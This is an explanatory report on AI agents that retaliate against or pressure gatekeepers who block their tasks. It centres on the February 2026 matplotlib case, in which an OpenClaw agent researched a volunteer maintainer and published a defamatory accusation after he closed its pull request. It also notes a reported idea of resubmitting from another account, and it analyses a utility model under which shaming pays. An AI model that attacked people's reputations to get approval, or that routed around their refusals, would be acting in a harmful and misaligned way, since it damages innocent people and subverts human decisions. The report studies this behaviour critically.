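# Public shaming and reputational pressure as tactics of AI agents blocked from finishing a task

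## Background: AI agents, and the difference between persuading, shaming and coercing

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can send emails, post comments and submit code as well as answer questions. Many of the tasks people give agents depend on someone else's decision, such as whether an editor accepts an article or a programmer accepts code into a project. If that person says no, the agent can stop or come back with a better case. It can also try to harm that person for refusing, for instance by damaging their reputation. In February 2026, a volunteer rejected an agent's code, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice.

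Reputational pressure means changing a person's decision by threatening or damaging their reputation. Public shaming is a form of it in which someone publicly accuses a named person of wrongdoing. Most of the vocabulary for both comes from disputes between humans.

### How an agent works

A chatbot produces text and waits for the next message. *ASTELD*, a classification of agent software by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous agent when its language model keeps information from one interaction to the next, plans several steps towards a goal set by a user, uses outside tools to carry out the plan, and may act without a human approving each step. The last property matters most for this report. On a five-level scale of autonomy, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system with no human oversight, *ASTELD* places OpenClaw as high as level four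 because it can break a complex goal into parts and work through them from start to finish.

OpenClaw is free, open-source agent software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It began in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages, and was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it took its present name on January 30, 2026. *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reproduces an announcement in which Steinberger wrote that the project had by then received over 100,000 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The program runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server, and the user talks to it through an ordinary messaging app. It works with a separate language model, which can be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, or a smaller model on the same machine. An OpenClaw agent therefore combines a chosen model with a particular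 person's files and accounts, and two agents may have little in common beyond the software.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes what happens after a message arrives. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the agent's own files and the conversation so far, and passes it to the model. The model's output may include a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool. The software checks the request against the tool's specification, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and passes it back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final reply, and the software saves the exchange. OpenClaw's core tools read, write and edit files and run commands. An agent that can run commands can sort a folder, but with the right passwords it can also publish a web page or post under an account name.

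Everything an agent carries over from one session to the next is stored in plain-text files, which are added to the prompt when a new session opens. The model itself does not change. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and dated files hold a daily log, so a refusal that the agent records on Monday can be in the prompt again on Thursday. SOUL.md, the personality file, describes who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using it for tone, opinions, humor and bluntness, and keeping operating rules in a separate file, AGENTS.md. The agent can rewrite all of these files, and so can the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets the agent up and runs it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by inviting the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and asking it to tell the user about any change.

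The current default files include some caution about acting in public. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* lists emails, tweets and public posts under "Ask first", and the personality template has a similar line about outbound actions that nobody requested. But these are prompt instructions, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them, and an operator can delete them in seconds. For stricter control, an operator can restrict the available tools or install a hook, a small program that inspects each tool call and can block it before it runs.

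An agent can also act without waiting for a message. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw by default started a run called a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login. The model read a checklist, if there was one, and dealt with whatever seemed to need attention. The software sent the resulting message only if the operator had chosen a destination. Ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates a "Proactive check" that runs every half hour, unless the model's provider sets another interval, and reports to the owner.

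The operator may be asleep, at work or not very interested while the agent is acting. There may be no platform company watching either. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that stores all data locally, with no central server between user and agent. An operator may therefore know little about what the agent is doing. For example, Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites for agents. Luo later discovered that it had created a profile on a dating platform and was screening potential matches without being explicitly told to.

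### Pull requests and the last step of a task

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. A stranger cannot change the shared version directly, so they usually copy the project, edit the copy and open a pull request, a page that shows the proposed lines beside the existing ones, with room for comments underneath. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then reads the proposal and either merges it into the project or closes it.

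Willison (2026), writing about the Python charting library matplotlib, calls sorting and reviewing incoming pull requests a thankless task. It can also be a large one. By OpenClaw's count, its 2.0 release of August 2026 comprised more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, 569 of them first-time contributors. Maintainers close pull requests for many reasons besides bad code. A correct change may not be worth the upkeep, since the people who merge it will have to maintain it. Many projects also label some easy tasks as good first issues for newcomers to learn on, and a maintainer may prefer to leave those to them.

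An AI agent working on software can use its own tools to find a problem, write a fix, run the tests and open a request to merge it, and it can retry any step that fails. Only the maintainers have permission to merge the fix. This makes them gatekeepers, meaning people whose approval the agent needs to finish its task. Forum moderators, journal editors and managers who sign off on payments are gatekeepers too. Their approval tends to come last because only then is there finished work to examine, and because what follows, such as publication, payment or release to users, is often hard to undo.

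When a project closes a pull request without merging it, the contributor can still keep the modified copy and even publish it, but the shared version won't include the change. Whether the refusal blocks an agent's task therefore depends on what the task was. An agent told to write a faster version of a function has finished once the function is faster, even if the project refuses the change, while an agent told to get a contribution accepted has not finished.

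### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of steering someone's behavior by how each one affects the target's decision. Its definitions were developed for AI agents that influence other AI agents, but most of their elements come from work on people and states, and they apply to human targets with little difficulty.

- **Persuasion** supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning. The target does what the persuader asks because that has become the option it prefers.
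- **Deception** supplies false premises. The target may reason perfectly well, but from things that are not so.
- **Coercion** changes the incentives attached to the target's options, by threatening costs and imposing them. The target complies to avoid or reduce those costs.

Suppose a maintainer judges that keeping a change out is worth 5 to the project and letting it in is worth 2. A contributor who points out that the change repairs a fault nobody had noticed may raise the 2 to a 6 by persuasion. A contributor who invents a test result may produce the same 6 by deception. Coercion makes refusing worse for the maintainer without changing their opinion of the code. If the maintainer also loses 4 by refusing, through damage to their reputation or lost evenings, then refusing is worth only 1, and they let the change in while still thinking it should stay out.

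A penalty gives the maintainer a reason to say yes only if it depends on their answer, which matters for shaming. A penalty that will come either way gives no such reason, and neither does one that has already come and that nobody can remove.

Other researchers classify influence on people by how much the target notices it and how much choice it leaves. Smith and colleagues avoid this because it is unclear what awareness or autonomy would mean when the target is an AI. Their approach seems better for shaming too, even when the target is human. A maintainer targeted by a hostile post notices it and remains free to keep the pull request closed, but the post still puts pressure on the decision through something other than reasons. Smith and colleagues also warn that the three forms often work together, which their own experiments confirmed.

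### Where public shaming fits

Shaming can combine argument, falsehood and reputational harm. For example, a post that accuses a maintainer of bigotry for closing a pull request may contain a real argument (the new code was faster) and a false statement (the maintainer never read it). It also damages the maintainer's reputation, because people who had never heard of the maintainer now connect the name with bigotry. The argument and the falsehood can change what the maintainer thinks about the code, but the reputational harm can affect the decision even if that opinion stays the same.

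Posts like this often depend on a moralising framing, which presents a practical or policy disagreement as a moral wrong such as prejudice. For example, people can dispute a rule against code from AI agents over quality or workload. Once a critic calls the rule discrimination, the dispute is also about the character of whoever applied it.

Smith and colleagues' list of techniques helps to analyze such a post. They class peer pressure, such as telling a target that all its peers already comply, as persuasion. Their coercion techniques include demonstrative punishment, conditional withdrawal and responsibility transfer. Demonstrative punishment imposes a penalty at once to show that the influencer can. Conditional withdrawal offers to undo a harm in return for approval. Responsibility transfer blames the target in advance for whatever goes wrong, which places a moral burden on its decision.

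A shaming post that appears after a refusal looks most like demonstrative punishment. Since the damage is already done, the post can change the maintainer's behavior only through what happens next. The author might retract the post if the maintainer relents or write another if the maintainer doesn't, or the maintainer might remember the episode when the next request arrives. Without some such link to what happens next, the post is retaliation, which hurts its target without coercing anyone. The link need not be explicit, since a maintainer can infer it from the timing alone.

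Coercion also requires "the power to hurt", as the economist Thomas Schelling called it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Without that power, a threat is just a statement about consequences. In shaming, the power comes from the readers, so an accusation that nobody reads does its target very little harm.

Blackmail is a demand backed by a threat to reveal something damaging, and the leverage lasts only while the information stays secret. Shaming begins with publication and doesn't require a secret, because the material can be already public or made up. An agent that threatens to publish a damaging private message unless a maintainer reopens its request is engaged in blackmail. If it publishes the message first and then offers to take the post down in return for reopening the request, the case is mixed, because the agent is bargaining over harm it has already done.

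Ordinary criticism is harder to separate from shaming, because fair criticism can hurt too. "Closing this was a mistake, since the change passes every test and halves the running time" may well embarrass the maintainer who closed it. But the criticism's force depends on whether it is true, and the maintainer can answer it with facts about the code. Shaming attacks the person, and it addresses an audience that has no part in the decision and whose main role is to think less of that person.

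The boundary is not sharp. A newspaper that exposes a landlord for turning tenants away because of their race also badly damages a named person's reputation, and most people would say it was right to. The word "shaming" describes how the pressure works, not whether the target deserves it. Smith and colleagues found it difficult in practice to separate even social pressure from plain argument. Their automatic scorer counted making a decision visible to managers as social pressure, and human annotators rejected around a third of its findings under that label and two others.

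### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something one pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something one pursues because it helps achieve something else. For example, someone who wants to be at a sister's wedding in another city might buy a train ticket. Being at the wedding is the final goal, at least for that weekend, and getting the ticket is instrumental, so the person would no longer need it if a friend offered a lift. Another passenger may have bought the same ticket to get to a football match. If a ticket inspector stops both of them at the barrier, getting past the inspector becomes an instrumental goal for each.

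An agent's "goal" can mean simply the outcome that its instructions and successive steps point towards, without implying desires or feelings. If an operator asks for faster charts in everyone's copy of a library, a merged pull request is a means to that goal, whereas if the operator asks for ten accepted contributions, the merges are the goal. The maintainer's approval is a means to the goal in both cases.

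## The matplotlib case of February 2026

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh over rejected code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, the Python charting library, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, had its own GitHub account and website, and blogged about its work as it went. Shambaugh described the episode in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog: *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), *More Things Have Happened*, *Forensics and More Fallout* and *The Operator Came Forward*. The agent's operator eventually published an anonymous statement.

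### The request

Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident* (2026), a timeline last updated on February 13, before the operator came forward, reports that the agent's GitHub account was ten days old when it approached matplotlib. The agent's name, MJ Rathbun, refers to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustaceans, and OpenClaw's branding features crabs and lobsters. On its website's *About MJ Rathbun* page, the agent introduced itself much as a person might on a CV, as a scientific programmer with "profound expertise" in Python, FORTRAN and other languages. But when a GitHub user asked whether it was human, it answered that it was an AI assistant running through OpenClaw.

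On February 10 the agent opened pull request 31132 in response to an issue that Shambaugh himself had written. The issue concerned NumPy, the library matplotlib uses to handle arrays of numbers. NumPy's column_stack function sets lists side by side as the columns of a table. Stacking the lists as rows with vstack, then swapping the rows and columns, gives the same table. This is faster because vstack copies each list into memory in one piece, while column_stack has to interleave the numbers.

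The shortcut works when both inputs are plain lists of the same length, but fails when one of them is already a table. For example, if the table has 19 rows and 3 columns and the list has 19 numbers, column_stack adds the list as a fourth column, but vstack stops with an error because it can't put a row of 19 numbers under rows of 3.

In Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post dated February 10, the agent reported that it had written a script to replace all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files, and that matplotlib's automated tests had failed almost immediately. It then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. The version it described a day later touched only three files. The post is modest in tone. The agent wrote that it should have tested the code on its own machine first, and that mechanical replacements are dangerous. The first next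 step it listed was to wait for the maintainers' review.

The benefit it claimed was a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

### The refusal

Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show that they understand the change. Shambaugh wrote that the maintainers had adopted this policy because coding agents had brought more low-quality contributions than volunteers could comfortably review. At first the problem had been people pasting in AI output. In the weeks before the incident, agents that seemed to act entirely on their own had begun to appear.

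Another reason was specific to this task, which matplotlib had labelled a "good first issue" to keep it for newcomers. Shambaugh had found the possible speedup, measured it and described the solution, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. He thought this time was worthwhile if a beginner learned from the task and perhaps stayed, but wasted if an agent did it.

So Shambaugh closed the request, commenting briefly that the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for humans. He regarded this as routine. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained that reviewers' time is scarce and that matplotlib expects whoever runs an agent to review its code before submitting it. The agent later complained that nobody had reviewed the code on its technical merits. It seems to have been right on that point, since Shambaugh's closing comment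 cited only policy.

Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, dates the closure to Wednesday, February 11, while Longterm Wiki gives February 10 to 11. The agent's blog fits both accounts. The agent was still waiting for review in a post dated February 10 and complained about the closure in one dated February 11. The blog stamps every post "12:00 am", so its timestamps don't help establish the hour of the closure.

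The agent wrote that it had gone from submitting the code to a public battle in two hours. According to Longterm Wiki, the attack came 30 to 40 minutes after Shambaugh closed the request. DeepakNess writes in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* that the agent's comment appeared in the thread about 30 minutes after the closure. If these figures are all right, Shambaugh closed the request within about an hour and a half of its submission. GitHub activity data that he collected later show only that the submission and the attack fell within the same eight hours.

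### The accusation

Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's second post about the affair, lists what it did next. It used GitHub's command-line program to retrieve Shambaugh's profile, list the issues and pull requests he had opened at matplotlib, and fetch the details of its own closed request. It found at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that matplotlib had merged. The agent took these as proof of hypocrisy, because one of them had produced a 25% speedup and its own request promised 36%. The comparison is weak because the two percentages come from different pieces of code and neither is relevant to who the task was for.

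The agent also looked for information about Shambaugh beyond GitHub. According to Longterm Wiki, its post mentioned his personal blog and his hobby projects, including computer models of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device. The post, titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, was about 1,100 words long and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote that it also presented invented details as fact.

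The agent then returned to the pull request and posted a comment addressing him by his username. The comment, which Willison reproduced, began, "I've written a detailed response about your gatekeeping behavior here," followed by a link. The first link did not work because the agent had formatted the address incorrectly, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed this under "Obstacles", along with its trouble finding a command-line tool.

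Most of that second post is laid out as a work report, with headings for what the agent did, what it learned and what should come next. The lessons included that research into a contributor's history is "weaponizable" and that blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responds or "doubles down", consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, keep contributing, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

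Shambaugh took the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's report only partly supports this. The report contains no offer to withdraw the accusation if he reopened the request, and the agent described the accusation as a permanent public record, which suggests retaliation more than coercion. But the agent also published plans to watch for his next move and document further incidents, which gave him grounds to expect more posts if he refused again.

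Longterm Wiki adds that the agent suggested getting around the refusal by closing the request and reopening it from a different account. This detail is less reliable than the rest because its source is a discussion on the forum Hacker News.

### The apology and the fate of the code

Shambaugh told the agent in the thread that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request. He said such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He wrote that someone who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation.

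The agent backed down and replied, "You're right that my earlier response was inappropriate and personal," according to Longterm Wiki. It also published a third post, dated February 11 like the other two, which survives in a stored copy, Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. In the post, the agent said it had crossed a line, responded personally and unfairly, and failed to uphold the project's code of conduct. It promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to focus its responses on the work rather than the people.

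The lessons in the agent's apology post are close to what Shambaugh had just told it. He had named review burden, trust, communication and community health among matplotlib's concerns. The agent wrote that maintainers set boundaries because of review burden, community goals and trust, and that the right move after a decision that feels wrong is to ask for clarification. The apology is weak evidence of lasting change, because a language model can easily produce agreement with a stern, detailed comment in its prompt, just as this one had produced indignation a few hours before.

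The accusation apparently stayed online. Longterm Wiki reported on February 13 that it had been removed or renamed, but Shambaugh, writing several days later with more information, said it had not come down after the apology. The post's address changed when the agent fixed its broken link, which may explain the confusion. The agent continued to submit code to other open-source projects and blog about it.

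Matplotlib's maintainers locked the thread after more than 180 comments, and the pull request stayed closed. In further discussion, they concluded that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth the effort. Shambaugh wrote that they would not have merged the code anyway.

One of his readers objected that this undercut the original refusal. The reader argued that if the change was not worth having, a human beginner would have wasted their time on it too, and that rejecting it on performance grounds would have avoided the whole dispute. The point about beginners is fair. But the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after the request was closed, so they did not yet have those grounds for rejecting it, and there is no way to know how the agent would have responded to a technical rejection.

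### The operator's statement

The agent kept running for six days after it published the accusation. Its operator then came forward anonymously and described the episode as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. Shambaugh reproduced much of the operator's statement.

The operator had set the agent up on a virtual machine with its own accounts, isolated from their personal data. They switched it between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. This also means outsiders can't tell which model wrote the accusation, so the case is poor evidence about any particular model.

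According to the operator's summary, the agent was to work on its own as a scientific programmer, looking for bugs in open-source research software, fixing them and opening pull requests. The summary does not mention getting changes merged, so on a literal reading the agent had done what the operator asked once it opened the pull request. The refusal blocked only the merge, yet the agent listed the closure in its report as an "obstacle encountered".

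The operator also told the agent to schedule its own recurring jobs for checking mentions on GitHub, finding projects, copying them, submitting changes and answering comments. Another instruction was to build a website and blog frequently about its work, including its engagement on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. By Longterm Wiki's count, the agent published 26 posts between February 8 and 12. It therefore needed no new tool or permission to write about Shambaugh in public. A post about a closed pull request was ordinary output for the agent, but this one was unusual in its target and content.

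Day-to-day supervision was slight. The operator described sending replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request or mentioned it, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". OpenClaw's default files, at least in their current form, include an instruction to ask before posting in public, but the operator was telling the agent to stop asking.

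The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and denied reading the post before it went up. Between those denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is literally an admission, although the context suggests that a "not" is missing. By their own account, the operator's only response after the agent passed on the negative feedback was "you should act more professional".

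The agent's account matched the operator's on the order of events but not on the wording of the instruction. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quoted, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing (tokens are the units of text that a model's provider charges for). It said this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident. Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on the comment, which mixed up the agent and its operator by giving the operator's name as MJ, the agent's own name.

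In the statement, the operator apologized to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quoted the apology alongside a farewell to the agent. The operator gave no reason for the six days. Shambaugh guesses that once the story had spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. The account then became inactive.

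### Who wrote the accusation

Shambaugh said in his first post that more than likely no human had told the agent to do this. Many readers doubted it, and he looked for evidence.

He assembled the account's GitHub activity around the incident using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. The activity continued for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The accusation came 8 hours in. The code submission and the apology also fell within those 59 hours.

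The 59-hour stretch of activity is good evidence that software was running the account, because hardly anyone works at a keyboard for that long. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh, because an operator could have typed one sentence at any point and let the agent do the rest. Shambaugh first presented the activity pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but in his last post he acknowledged that the operator could have been sending it messages throughout.

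Much of the other evidence also indicates that a model composed the accusation, but doesn't rule out that someone asked for it. The agent's posts have the familiar marks of machine-written text, such as frequent dashes, bold type, lists and a uniformly grave tone, while the operator's statement is rambling and has spelling mistakes. The agent's apostrophes are straight, while the operator's are curly, as a word processor would make them. The agent also researched Shambaugh and wrote two posts of around a thousand words each faster than a person could have done by hand.

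The evidence that the operator did not direct the accusation is mostly the operator's own word and behavior. Shambaugh thought deliberate trolling was less likely because the agent apologized and attacked nobody else. The accusation also stayed up after the apology, and an operator who was watching closely would presumably have taken it down. There was little reason to expect that a quarrel over a few lines of plotting code would become news. The operator also eventually came forward, when they could have stayed silent.

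The operator also released the agent's personality file, whose combative lines might have led it to attack without a direct order. A copy the agent posted matches the file, except that the last few lines are missing. But the operator could publish on the agent's blog, and posted the statement there, so the two copies are not independent.

Activity logs would do much to settle the matter. OpenClaw saves its exchanges, so a record of the operator's messages from those hours probably existed on the virtual machine. Outsiders have only the agent's public activity on GitHub and its blog.

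The sceptics' simplest point is that a person can easily prompt an agent into such an attack. Willison, whom Longterm Wiki quotes, called this trivial to do while staying in full control, though he allowed that an OpenClaw agent might also do it on its own. One of Shambaugh's readers thought an operator had probably wanted to punish a maintainer for not appreciating the agent. Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks through their websites. The same reader replied that nobody would ask for an attack in those words, but would ask for an emotional response arguing against discrimination.

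Another reader suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally, because the agent's other posts were about code and this one was a tirade. The tone did change, as the modest post of February 10 shows. Longterm Wiki treats a similar contrast, between the tirade and the calm apology, as a sign of autonomy, on the grounds that an agent in a loop would reassess after negative feedback. Since the same kind of shift can support either conclusion, it is probably weak evidence for both.

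The operator may also have had a financial motive to stage the attack, if they expected it to lead to cryptocurrency tokens. Shambaugh noted that someone had created a token named after the agent within an hour or two of the story becoming popular on Hacker News. Longterm Wiki dates the tokens it found to the following day, and puts the value of the larger one at about $569,000 when the page was written. Neither source found a link between the tokens and the operator, and Shambaugh thought opportunists were the more likely explanation.

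In his final post Shambaugh put numbers on the possibilities:

- **75%** that the agent wrote and published the accusation without the operator directing, reviewing or approving it.
- **20%** that the operator told it to, or saw what was happening and approved.
- **5%** that there was no agent at work and a human was posing as one, either writing the text or prompting it in an ordinary chat session.

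He took the last possibility seriously partly because nothing like this had happened before. He also cited an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The 59 hours of activity and the speed of the writing make 5% seem about right, or even too high.

The 75% covers a range of cases. At one end, the operator wrote a combative personality file and then paid little attention. At the other, the agent made the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added others.

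These estimates are Shambaugh's own, and he was the target of the attack. They also depend heavily on an anonymous statement from someone with a strong reason to play down their own part. Still, Shambaugh set out the evidence against his view at length, and nobody has produced a message in which the operator orders the attack. It would also be defensible to rate the first two possibilities as closer to equally likely.

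Shambaugh argued that whether the operator or the agent initiated the post matters less than people think, because defamation that is easy to produce and untraceable is dangerous either way. That is surely right for the person being defamed, but the question matters more to anyone who wants to know what agents do when a person refuses them something. If the operator ordered the post, a human chose to shame Shambaugh and the agent only carried out the order.

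## Why a blocked agent might target the person who blocked it

An agent can have a reason to attack a maintainer without resenting them. If one person's refusal is all that prevents the agent from finishing its task, anything that changes that person's decision finishes the task. This is true whether the task is to speed up a charting library, publish an article or obtain a refund.

### What an accusation is worth

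A simple model shows when an attack would pay. Score each action open to the agent as follows:

*worth = (chance of success × value of the task) − cost to the agent − (weight given to harm × harm)*

The chance of success is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. The loss is whatever the agent gives up by acting, such as computing time or a banned account. Harm means harm to other people, and its weight is how much it counts in the agent's choice. An agent might hold back from a post to avoid the loss, because it expects a ban, or to avoid the harm, because the post would hurt somebody. Its behavior is the same in both cases while a ban is likely, but only the second reason still applies when a ban is unlikely.

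Suppose, using invented numbers, that finishing the task is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Resubmitting the code has a 2% chance of success, with 0.01 subtracted for effort. Publicly shaming the maintainer has a 5% chance of success and takes the same effort.

| Action | Chance × value | Cost | Worth if harm has no weight | Worth if weighted harm is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
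| Resubmit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shame | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

If the agent gives no weight to harm, shaming is its best option even though it fails 19 times out of 20. Shaming only has to beat the alternatives, which may be poor after a firm refusal. But a little concern for the maintainer reverses the result. Shaming ties with resubmitting once the weighted harm reaches 0.03, and at 0.1 it is clearly worse than giving up.

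Shaming is also the worse option if it is too unlikely to work. If its chance of success falls to 0.015, it is worth 0.005, half as much as resubmitting, so even an agent indifferent to harm would leave the maintainer alone. The argument therefore depends as much on how people respond to accusations as on what the agent cares about.

The agent's choice also depends on how much it values the task. If that value rises from 1 to 10, resubmitting is worth 0.19 and shaming is worth 0.39, even after subtracting the weighted harm of 0.1. The agent now publishes the accusation, although its concern for the maintainer has not changed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the term "rapid swamping" for an extreme version of this, in which an agent could value its goals so much that achieving them would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. A flat rule against attacking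 people would avoid this problem because it would apply however much the agent valued the task.

The table also leaves out other options, which makes shaming look better. An agent that is allowed to contribute to any project can try another one. If a similar fix has a 20% chance of acceptance there and the extra effort subtracts 0.01, moving on is worth 0.19, far more than shaming. Asking the maintainer what would make the change acceptable might also be worth more than shaming. Shaming looks best to an agent that needs this particular approval and has run out of ordinary ways to get it.

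The model shows which action a given set of numbers favors. Whether real agents choose in anything like this way is a separate question.

### Instrumental convergence

The idea that harmless goals can give a machine reasons to do harm is older than today's agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals from being changed. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gave the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

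An article in Scientific American applies the same reasoning to a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its off switch, and even to kill anyone who might interfere with the errand. This example is closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because a person becomes a target just because they could stop the task.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom's candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

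Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In the simple model, an agent could be very good at estimating its chances of success and still give no weight to harm, so its intelligence alone would not protect the maintainer.

Bostrom qualified the convergence thesis from the start, noting that acquiring technology and resources takes effort and that competition with other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands. He also wrote that the thesis predicts which instrumental goals agents will pursue, but not their specific actions. So even if the thesis is right, it doesn't predict that an agent will write a hostile blog post.

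### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measured it by averaging the best results the agent could get from a given state under each possible set of rewards, with a correction for the reward of the starting state.

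The proof depends on counting. Suppose a machine can either shut down permanently or enter a room, where it can settle permanently in state A or state B. Long-run rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six different orders, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the machine does best by entering the room.

The general theorem applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state with no exit, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so most arrangements favor staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favor staying alive even if they are nothing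 like the game's real scoring.

The theorem covers optimal behavior in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to extend further, but acknowledged that learned behavior is rarely optimal in complicated environments. The count also treats every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others.

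The theorem may even imply the opposite for the blocked agent. Unlike a shutdown, a closed pull request leaves the agent able to do almost everything it could do before. If publishing an accusation gets its account banned, it will have fewer options than if it had accepted the refusal, so an agent that tends to keep its options open would have some reason not to publish.

Thorstad has a more basic objection to the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favor entering it. Then either the danger has an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do.

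Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards reveals much about any actual agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was never likely to have those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more arrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make this person more likely to commit a crime. The objection seems right for language models too, because their behavior comes from training and instructions rather than randomly shuffled rewards.

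### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Bostrom's thesis starts from the claim that something would help an agent and concludes that the agent is likely to pursue it. Thorstad calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. The weight on harm in the simple model represents these other concerns.

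The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing therefore depends on what it requires, how likely it is to work and what the alternatives are.

Gallow then asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random. Given any two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two actions or several stages, the agent is biased towards actions that leave less to chance and those that allow more choices later, and in many decisions it is biased towards keeping its current desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote,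 argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow's first pattern counts slightly against shaming, since the outcome of a public accusation depends on how strangers and the target react. But Gallow's result is about random desires, and a blocked agent has a task from its operator that needs someone's approval. Whether the agent has reason to make an accusation depends on that task, not on whether most conceivable goals would favor one. The result therefore does little to weaken the argument for pressure, and the billionaire example applies to that argument directly.

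Another difficulty, which Sharadin raises in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, is that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The simple model assumes that an action promotes a goal by making success more likely. This is a natural assumption when the goal is to get a pull request merged, which either happens or doesn't, but it is less obvious for a vague instruction such as "be helpful to science".

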